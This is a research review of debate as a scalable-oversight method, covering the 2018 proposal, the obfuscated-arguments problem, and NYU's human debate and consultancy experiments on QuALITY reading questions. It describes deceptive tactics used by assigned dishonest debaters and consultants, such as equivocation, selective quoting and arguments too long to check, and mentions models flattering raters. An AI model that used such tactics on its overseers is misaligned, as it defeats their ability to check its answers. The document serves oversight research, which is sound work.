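# Human debate experiments at New York University and their continuation with language models, 2022 to 2024

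## The debate proposal and the reading test used to try it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, debate is a method for supervising a system on questions that its supervisor cannot answer or check unaided. Two debaters argue for opposed answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018. From 2022, a group at New York University (NYU) tested it, at first with people in every role. By 2024, language models were doing much of the debating in experiments at NYU, at Google DeepMind and by a team with co-authors from Anthropic. The main measure in nearly all of this work is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends up favouring the correct answer. The NYU group's first experiments found that debate did not improve judge accuracy, but a redesigned experiment in 2023 found a gain.

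Such a method is needed because of how developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the situation to hiring a physicist and paying him by how good his answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect work. A model that has absorbed more physics than its raters may likewise be able to give the right answer and still give a wrong one, and the raters would not notice. Researchers call methods for supervising a system under these conditions scalable oversight.

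### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training agents through a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to raise its chance of winning. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

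"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument from a very large tree of possible ones, and that line is good evidence about the tree only if both debaters are strong. If Bob had not known about expedited passports, for example, the judge would have chosen Alaska.

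Irving and colleagues made the intuition precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, roughly meaning that its running time stays manageable as questions grow. Alone, H can settle only questions q that it can compute directly, as H(q). If an agent may supply a supporting statement x for H to check, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that some x passes the check. An opponent who may reply with y extends this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where Alice wins only if H accepts her statement whatever the reply. Each further round adds another quantifier. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

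Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob names that half. They keep splitting the range this way until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks. The judge settles a question about exponentially many numbers with some addition and one primality test.

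The proposal rests on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For training on debate to reward truth, both agents must be trying to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium of the game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The training procedure must be able to find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, and stay near it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. The resulting agents must also be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures, since otherwise developers have a reason to skip the method. The judge must be good enough too, but people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a sound rebuttal may fail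 against such a belief. Irving and colleagues treated the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie as an empirical question, to be answered separately for each setting.

Experiments with debaters who do not learn from the game can test only part of this, namely whether honesty wins in front of a given judge. In the game as proposed, nobody has to lie, and both agents may even defend the same answer. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one agent, the honest debater, and a wrong answer to the other, the dishonest debater. The later studies at NYU did the same. If the honest debater beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well would adopt it. Experiments support this inference only if the liars are skilled, because a clumsy liar's loss is very weak evidence that honesty wins.

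The 2018 paper reports one such experiment, which used no language. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two agents that could see the whole image each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing three pixels each. An image counted as a success only if the honest agent could beat all nine possible wrong digits, which it did on 88.9% of images. When the agents did not commit in advance, so the dishonest agent could switch between wrong digits, the figure was 74.4%.

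### Two early trials with text and physics

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, applied the idea to reading comprehension. For each answer option, an agent picked sentences from a passage to convince a question-answering model that the option was right. The researchers trained the agents on the model's reactions alone, without an answer key. They then showed the chosen sentences to people. On English exams for Chinese students, with four options per question, people who saw one sentence from a leading agent chose that agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was correct and 31.1% when it was wrong.

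That advantage for truth is smaller than it looks, because people who saw no sentence at all already picked the correct answer 52.5% of the time and any given wrong one 15.8%. The evidence therefore added about 22 points for right answers and about 15 for wrong ones, nearly doubling how often people picked a given wrong answer. When people saw the sentences of all the competing agents together, about a fifth of the passage, they reached 73.2% accuracy at best, against 82.3% with the full text. Sentences chosen only for their similarity to the question gave 69.7%. With 100 test questions, 3.5 points is a thin margin in favor of competition between agents, which could only quote and not argue.

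The OpenAI team that included Barnes and Christiano had people debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems that need little calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the debate away from weak parts of their case. Barnes and colleagues then introduced stricter rules. Each debater made a few short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with a single contested objection. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. For example, they could use "the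 iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and its air bubble, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. That copy cannot know which meaning will later be convenient.

This fixed a good deal, but not what *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, called the obfuscated arguments problem. The prime-counting game works because Bob knows which half of Alice's count is wrong, and the problem arises when he doesn't. In the post's example, the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long, has prime factors. The honest debater cites a test that shows the number is composite, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime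 factor below X and none above it, hence none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, though he cannot tell which. A judge who checks a few steps will find them sound in the honest argument and almost always sound in the dishonest one.

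Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But as far as they could tell, they could construct similar arguments, indistinguishable from honest ones, for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small relative to the computation spent on training. Their evidence comes from a few skilled people trying to break their own rules, and it includes no accuracy figure to compare with the later studies. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem in theory. The 2018 result assumed an honest side that could simulate exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially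 many, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. Natural ways of breaking a problem into simpler subproblems still run into obfuscated arguments, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*.

### Sandwiching and the two kinds of gap

Testing an oversight method requires knowing the right answers, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows them. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this that she called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group then uses the oversight method to try to match the stronger group's judgments. For example, people who know only English would try to supervise a model that translates into French, and their results would be compared with the judgments of people fluent in both languages. The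 experts must not take part until the results are scored.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022) builds a research programme around the design, in which researchers repeat such trials and revise the oversight method between them. In the first trial, people simply questioned a chat model about two hard sets of questions, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a variant in which human debaters stand in for the model. A reading test makes it easy to establish the lower and upper comparison points. The accuracy of a naive judge, who sees only the question and answer options, sets the lower one, and that of an expert judge, who can read the source text, estimates the highest accuracy attainable.

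Debaters can have two kinds of advantage over a judge, and the difference affects how far any of these results generalize. They may be able to read something the judge cannot (an information gap), or they may be better at the task itself (a capability gap). In the later experiments, a capability gap means that the debaters are stronger models than the judge. Debate was motivated mostly by the capability gap, but in 2018 few models outclassed people at anything worth debating. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested using an information gap instead, by giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see.

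The substitution makes the judge's task easier in one respect. A debater can settle a dispute about a hidden text by quoting it, since software can confirm to the judge that the quotation is exact. The quotation then works like a revealed pixel in the digit game. A quotation can't settle a physics dispute in this way for a judge who doesn't understand buoyancy. Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about a hidden text but preferred physics, partly because they wanted concepts unfamiliar to the judge, whereas NYU chose hidden texts. Obfuscated arguments are probably harder to make about a short story that both debaters can read in full, so success there would be weak evidence that debate can overcome the problem that stopped the physics debates.

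### How QuALITY was built

The texts came from *QuALITY*, a dataset that NYU had originally made to test whether language models could understand long documents. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 381 English texts of up to about 6,000 words and hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four answer options.

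Every question then went to two sets of readers. Five timed readers read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Another three or five people read the whole text with no time limit before answering. They also said whether the question had a single best answer and which wrong option was the best distractor. Writers earned a bonus when most timed readers failed a question that untimed readers got right. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority of readers agreed on the answer and a majority found it answerable and unambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. The hard subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most timed readers got wrong.

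"Hard" here means hard to look up in under a minute. In a sample of questions, the majority answer of three new readers with unlimited time was correct on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. In nearly a fifth of the ratings for hard questions, untimed readers judged that answering required no more than a sentence or two of context, so a single well-chosen quote might settle some of them. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the text gives 26.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

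About three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the 2023 experiment used only these. A judge may already know something about unemployment or the history of a city, but not about a fictional character's motives. In 91% of debates, the judges of Michael and colleagues gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right before they read any argument. With the exam passages used by Perez and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw no passage were right twice as often as chance. Fiction is less effective at ruling out prior knowledge when the judge is a model, because the stories are in the public domain and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that they were in the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. This is not a problem when the model is a debater, since debaters have the text anyway.

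A debate between two sides also needs two answers rather than four. Michael and colleagues kept the correct option and the wrong one that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor, so that the dishonest debater had a defensible answer to argue for. A judge who guesses would then score 50%. The same is true in consultancy, their comparison condition, in which one expert argues for a single answer that is correct half the time. With only two options, however, the judge knows that one of them is right, which a real supervisor would not know.

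The researchers also had to decide how to keep the judge ignorant. A commenter on Cotra's post had pointed out that anyone can be made a non-expert by giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. The NYU researchers tried both. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that judges in the 2022 experiments, which found no benefit from debate, could look at the story for a short time. In the 2023 experiments, judges saw only the passages that the debaters quoted.

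## One and two rounds of written argument, 2022

In the 2022 experiments, judges had access to the whole story but not enough time to read it. The experts who wrote the arguments were freelancers who had read the story at their own pace and earned money for making one of two answers convincing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one written argument for each answer. A second study, in October 2022, added a round of rebuttals. In both studies, judges did no better with the arguments than without them, although quotations from the story did help in the first.

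### One argument for each answer

Fourteen writers supplied the arguments. The researchers picked them from 112 applicants after a trial in which two team members rated how convincing their arguments were. For each question, a writer argued for one answer in at most 500 characters, or about 85 words, and attached one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each. Writers had to highlight the snippets in the story, so the quotations were exact. They argued for right and wrong answers about equally often. Nobody told them which answers were right, though someone who has read the whole story can usually tell.

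Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus for each judge who picked the answer they had argued for. The bonus was 10 cents for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. A separate group of judges, five per question, determined these bonuses while the writing was under way. If they were right about 70% of the time, as the judges in the main experiment were, writers earned about 35 cents for defending a right answer and about 75 cents for defending a wrong one. This gave them good reason to try hard when defending wrong answers, which a fair test requires.

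The main experiment used 194 judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, all of whom had scored above 90% on a test with short passages. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked. They then started a timer and had 90 seconds with the full story, followed by 30 seconds to choose an answer. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer.

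When the timer started, judges also saw material that varied by condition. In the first condition, they got only the story. In the second, they also got the snippets for both answers and could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the text. The third added the arguments. Judges rotated through all three conditions but never saw the same question twice, and three judges answered each question.

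Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by how the wrong answer had qualified for the experiment. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of QuALITY's five timed readers had chosen it or if more than half of the untimed readers had called it the best distractor. About half the questions met both criteria.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
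|---|---|---|---|
| Timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quoted snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points over the story alone. Adding arguments to the snippets lowered it by about 2 to 5 points. Judges with both still did 1 to 5 points better than judges with only the story, so without a condition that had snippets but no arguments, this small gain would have seemed to come from the arguments.

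The paper concludes that the arguments had no clear effect and gives no significance test for the drop. The released data cover 1,472 questions, so each condition probably includes more than 4,000 judgments. If these were all independent, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about two points. It is somewhat wider because the same people judged many questions. Even so, the drop in all three rows makes a true benefit of more than a point or two unlikely.

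However, the condition with snippets and no arguments already contained part of a debate, because one writer had chosen quotations to support the right answer and another had chosen quotations to support the wrong one. Judges gained from seeing both sets, which is weak evidence that opposed parties reveal useful evidence. It is weak because the study had no condition with quotations from a neutral source, and in the 2019 trial by Perez and colleagues, such quotations had done almost as well as those chosen by competing agents. The snippets may also have helped just by showing judges where in a long story to look.

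Judges do not seem to have spent much time on the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds when given only snippets and 57 seconds when given both snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments take around 40 seconds to read, so judges either skimmed them or read them instead of the story. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and the rest fitted neither group. Reading the snippets was associated with higher accuracy, but reading the arguments was not.

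Some of the influence that the arguments did have on judges had little to do with their content. Every ten extra words made judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer an argument supported, and every extra snippet added 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not help judges tell which answer was correct.

Parrish and colleagues thought the problem was more likely to be that the arguments did not respond to each other than that the 90-second limit was too short. Each writer had made a case without answering the other side's, so a judge who read two plausible cases had no help in finding the flaw in either. When some judges complained during the writing phase that they could not get through the arguments in 60 seconds, the researchers tried limits of 90 and 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, and judges who had only the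 story gained most from the extra time.

### A round of rebuttals

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this by hiring new freelancers (10 according to the main text, 12 according to the appendix) to attack the arguments from the first study. The freelancers read the story and the arguments for both answers, then wrote a counter-argument to one of those arguments and could add more snippets. For each judge they persuaded, they earned a bonus of 20 cents if their side was right and 75 cents if it was wrong.

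The paper illustrates this with a randomly chosen question about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them. Both writers quoted the ship's plea to a passenger not to hurt himself, since its masters would be displeased. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The dishonest writer argued that the plea refers to masters in the plural and that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

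In the second round, the dishonest side called the honest argument deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent. It quoted a line about rabbits in a snare as evidence that the ship was a trap. The honest side repeated that there are no bounty hunters in the story and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

No quotation can prove that a story never mentions something. A judge who has the story can search it, but one who doesn't has to reason that the other side would have quoted a mention if there were one. In this exchange the dishonest side resorted to "context clues", which a careful judge might take as an admission that it had no better evidence. But the exchange ended there, so nobody could question it further.

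The counter-arguments seem to have been decent. Members of the team read four of the stories and scored every argument from 1 to 10 against the best case they could think of for the same side. Counter-arguments averaged 7.9 for right answers and 7.1 for wrong ones, compared with 7.5 and 7.2 for first-round arguments. About 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they attacked. The null result is therefore unlikely to be due to writers ignoring their instructions, although the raters knew the purpose of the study and which answers were right.

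The judges this time were freelancers too. The researchers chose 32 of 144 applicants, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and put them through a three-step pilot. The judges first answered with no time limit and no access to the story, using either the snippets alone or the snippets and arguments. They answered again after seeing the second-round material, and a third time after up to five minutes with the story. The researchers kept the 16 who were most accurate at the last step. This may have favoured people who are good at finding answers in a text by themselves and so need arguments least.

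The first two steps of this pilot amounted to a hidden-passage debate, in which the judge sees only what the debaters quote, as in the 2023 experiment. Parrish and colleagues report only how long the pilot's judges took, not how often they were right. In the main experiment, judges had the story from the start. They made one judgment with the first-round material and another with the second-round material added, and had five minutes for each. In half of the comparison, judges saw only the story and the snippets the writers had chosen, without the arguments and counter-arguments.

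### Paying judges to admit doubt

Judges answered on a seven-position slider, with the middle position for abstaining. The researchers wanted to know whether arguments might at least help judges recognise when they were unsure, which would be useful where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, so they set the bonuses to reward abstaining when unsure. Under the initial scheme, abstaining earned 15 cents, and moving the slider one notch towards an answer earned 30 cents if the answer was right and lost 5 cents if it was wrong. A judge who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 cents from moving one notch, slightly more than from abstaining. At 55%, the judge can expect only about 14 cents, so abstaining pays better.

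Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. Several explained in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive, or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded better. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and the penalty for a wrong answer one notch from the middle of the scale to 17 cents. They calculated that abstaining was now the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. They also told the judges that it was far better to abstain than to be wrong. The following table gives the results under both schemes. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows accuracy among judges who did not abstain.

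| Incentive to abstain | Judgment | Arguments shown | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when not abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weak | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Weak | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Weak | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Strong | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
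| Strong | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Strong | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Strong | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

With the weak incentive, judges who read arguments were correct less often than judges who did not, by 2.0 percentage points at the first judgment and 2.6 after the counter-arguments. They abstained slightly less and made more mistakes, including more mistakes they were very sure about. With the strong incentive, the arguments made judges abstain a little more, and when they chose an answer, they were right as often as judges without arguments.

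The study was designed to test counter-arguments, but they had almost no effect on judges' accuracy. With the weak incentive, accuracy stayed flat from the first judgment to the second, whether judges read counter-arguments or saw only some extra snippets. With the strong incentive, accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points for judges who read counter-arguments and by 3.4 points for those who saw only the snippets. Most of the 4.1-point rise therefore probably came from seeing more quotations and taking a second look at the story.

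Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do some harm when little is at stake and none when judges have to be careful. The table is consistent with this, but the statistical tests do not establish it. An analysis of variance tests whether the differences between conditions are larger than chance variation among judges would produce. The factors here were arguments, first versus second judgment, and weak versus strong incentive. When abstentions were excluded, none of these factors had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination. In a second analysis, which used all seven slider positions, only the incentive had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). Practice could also explain this effect, because the strong incentive came later, when the judges were more experienced.

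The 12 in that formula implies that the analysis used 13 judges, so it apparently left out three of the 16. With 13 people, a within-person comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average effect is at least about 0.85 times its standard deviation across people. The paper does not report that standard deviation. If it were 8 points, the study could have reliably detected the effect of arguments only if they changed accuracy by roughly 7 points or more.

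The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit, such as one that would bring time-limited judges close to the 89% accuracy that untimed readers reached on QuALITY's hard questions. It does not distinguish a gain of two or three percentage points from no gain or slight harm. The single-turn study is better evidence against a small benefit because it had thousands of judgments per condition, but it did not include counter-arguments.

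### Possible reasons for the null results

Parrish and colleagues noticed that some questions had one clearly right answer and one plainly false one, which put the dishonest writer at a strong disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, for instance of a story's mood, and both answers could be defended to some extent. They suspected that the interpretive questions made debate about reading comprehension especially difficult. But these questions would limit accuracy in every condition, so they cannot fully explain why arguments failed to help with the factual ones.

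A year later, after their redesigned experiment had found a benefit, Michael and colleagues at NYU pointed out that the earlier judges could skim the story themselves. If judges learn about as much from skimming as from the arguments, they have little reason to pay attention to the arguments. The single-turn figures are consistent with this. Judges given only the story and 90 seconds answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, well above chance, so the information gap was already smaller than the design suggests.

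The 2023 paper states that judges had 90 seconds with the story in both studies, but in the second study they had five minutes per judgment, or up to ten minutes per question. The correct figure makes the explanation more plausible for the second study, because in five minutes a person can read perhaps a quarter of a 5,000-word story, or look for the parts that bear on the question. In the alien-ship example, a judge could have looked for bounty hunters in the story without needing either side's account. The longer limit also makes it less likely that the arguments failed because judges had no time to read them.

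Michael and colleagues also mention that the 2022 judges could not question the debaters, for example to clear up confusion about the plot or to ask for the sentence after a quotation. In pilots for the 2023 experiment, the team had tried debates without input from the judge, in which the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters repeated the same points, and judges were sometimes left with basic confusions. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early, because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. These observations make the explanation plausible, but the team gives no accuracy figures for the pilots.

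Their remaining explanation is that people write differently when they expect a reply. A debater who knows that the opponent may reply has a reason to avoid claims that a reply would expose. The two-turn study didn't create this incentive, because it reused first-round arguments written for the earlier single-turn format and allowed no reply to the counter-arguments. No writer in either study therefore had to defend a misleading claim. In 2023, by contrast, the judge could always ask for another round.

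These explanations are conjectures, and Michael and colleagues word them cautiously. No study with human debaters separately varied the judge's access to the story, the chance to ask questions and the prospect of rebuttal. The 2023 experiment changed all three at once, along with the participants and the method of choosing questions. It also compared debate with consultancy, whereas the 2022 comparison was with judges who had the same story and quotations but no arguments. Debate could improve on consultancy and still add nothing for a judge who already has good quotations.

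*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested the number of rounds separately, with language models as debaters. An appendix reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates between models trained for each format, even though the models in one-turn debates could not respond to each other. This is evidence against the idea that the 2022 experiments failed only because they had too few rounds. However, it comes from trained models rather than freelancers, and adding a second fixed turn differs from letting the judge prolong the debate.

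## Live debates between people, 2023

In the 2023 experiment, debaters knew that an opponent would answer them and that the judge could keep asking questions. Michael and colleagues collected 154 such debates between February and August 2023, and also ran 96 consultancies for comparison. Judges ended up favouring the correct answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. This was the NYU group's first positive result for debate, but the difference was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

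Nineteen people took part, serving as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. They made up half the team, according to Michael (2024) in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research. Six others were members of the research team, three of whom had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. The researchers wanted the strongest debaters they could find because they were using people as a stand-in for future AI systems that argue well.

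The questions came from QuALITY's hard subset, limited to those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that readers said needed more than a sentence or two of context. The second condition was meant to exclude questions that a debater could settle with one quotation, but it didn't always work. In a debate about who owned an asteroid, the honest debater opened by quoting a line that gave the right answer almost word for word, and the dishonest debater could only suggest that the character who said it was lying. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose from 50% to 85% after one round, and the judge ended the debate at 99% after three.

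### A debate about a spy story

In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm, and two judges had to decide why. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. A debate led one judge to the right answer, while a consultancy led the other to the wrong one. Michael and colleagues chose the example for this contrast, so it shows how debate can help but not how often it does.

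The judge, who has read only the question and the two answers, starts by giving each answer a probability, in this case 50%. Each debater then writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. A speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge sees the quotes highlighted in yellow, and a side panel lists them all in the order they occur in the story. The judge sees the two speeches only when both are finished, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay could give them away.

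The honest debater opened by quoting a report that two Cuban agents, under arrest over a cache of arms, were complaining that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favoured any disturbance close to the United States. The judge overlooked the honest debater's mention of arms, moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer, and questioned both sides.

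After the openings, the debaters take turns, so the second can respond to what the first just wrote. They can also see the judge's probabilities and know which points have failed to persuade. In the second round, the honest debater quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, which matched the Cubans' complaint. The dishonest debater answered that Russia and Cuba were allies against the United States. The judge, who now gave the right answer a 60% probability, asked one debater to explain how the framing had worked and the other to quote more of the passage about the arms sale.

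The honest debater then quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. At the judge's request, the dishonest debater quoted the beginning of the sale, which also shows Pashkov pocketing that invoice. The judge ended the debate assigning 99% probability to the right answer.

Every quotation in this debate was genuine, including the one about disturbances near the United States. A judge who saw only that quotation would have had good reason to choose the wrong answer. The line about the invoice showed which answer was correct, and only the honest debater had a reason to look for it.

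### How judges earned their scores

After each round, the judge decides whether to continue or to stop. If the judge stops, the current probabilities become the final judgment. Everyone then sees the correct answer and fills in a feedback form. The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. A judge who ends with 90% on the right answer after two continuations scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25. With 90% on the wrong answer, p is only 0.1 and the score is about −3.42. A judge who stops at once and says 50% scores −1.

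The logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In one debate, the honest debater lied about the story, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended with 99% on the wrong answer after three continuations, scoring about −6.8. The rule is also what statisticians call strictly proper, meaning that judges get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely can expect about −0.88 by saying so and about −1.10 by claiming to be 90% sure, before any deduction for length.

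The deduction for length exists because a debate without limits would eventually reveal the whole story. One round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story, which had about 27,700 characters. With a deduction of 0.05 per continuation, another round is worthwhile for a judge who is 90% confident if it is likely to raise that confidence by about two percentage points. The researchers expected this to give judges enough reason to keep going, but many still stopped too early, possibly because another round also took time and effort.

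Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave their answer, with no deduction for length. A deduction would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. The scores determined places on three leaderboards, for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. They did not affect judges' pay, which was hourly.

### Consultancy as a worst case

In consultancy, the judge sees the same question and two answers as in a debate but deals with only one expert, who defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The consultant can write 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of verified quotes, so the judge gets as much material per round as in a debate. The judge knows which answer the consultant is defending but not whether it is correct, and can ask questions for as long as they find it worthwhile.

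Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. In both, a non-expert deals with a single expert who may be unreliable. A model trained with RLHF might mislead people only occasionally, for instance by telling them what they want to hear, and might be right much more than half the time. But consultants defend a wrong answer half the time, and those who do set out to deceive. Other researchers later questioned this baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes it as weakened by "forced false advocacy".

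Judges could test a lone consultant with questions, and a consultant who refused to answer would have looked dishonest at once. In regular feedback sessions, participants worked out better tactics. Judges learned to ask for the text around a quotation, to ask for evidence against the other answer, and to confront the consultant with the judge's own version of the story. Dishonest consultants learned to claim there was no evidence for the other answer, or to keep a judge's trust by seeming cooperative.

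Judges sometimes reached the right answer by persisting. One question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body is altered for life on another planet. The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant argued for superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quotations and asked for the missing text by its position in the story. The consultant supplied the words on either side of one clause but left out the clause itself, which says that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge asked again, got the clause, and assigned a final probability of 90% to the right answer after nine speeches from the consultant.

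The consultancy about "The Cool War" was even longer, at eleven speeches. The consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States. When the judge asked what a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not their claim that a Russian had framed them. The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. In the end, the judge put 60% on the wrong answer while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something. This scored about −1.82, so the judge would have done better to say 50% at the start.

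### Accuracy, length and calibration

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |
| Calibration error of final judgments | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The highest attainable accuracy was below 100% because some of QuALITY's answers are disputable or wrong. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the answer marked as correct was right. They rated it fully disputable 10% of the time and probably or certainly wrong about 3% of the time. Treating each disputable question as a coin flip, Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5%. Accuracy was therefore 8.5 percentage points below the ceiling with debate and 18.5 points below it with consultancy.

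The true ceiling may be higher, because participants can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind. One question asked for the specialties of two doctors, which are medicine and surgery in the story. The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The judge put 60% on "Unknown", the correct answer in the dataset.

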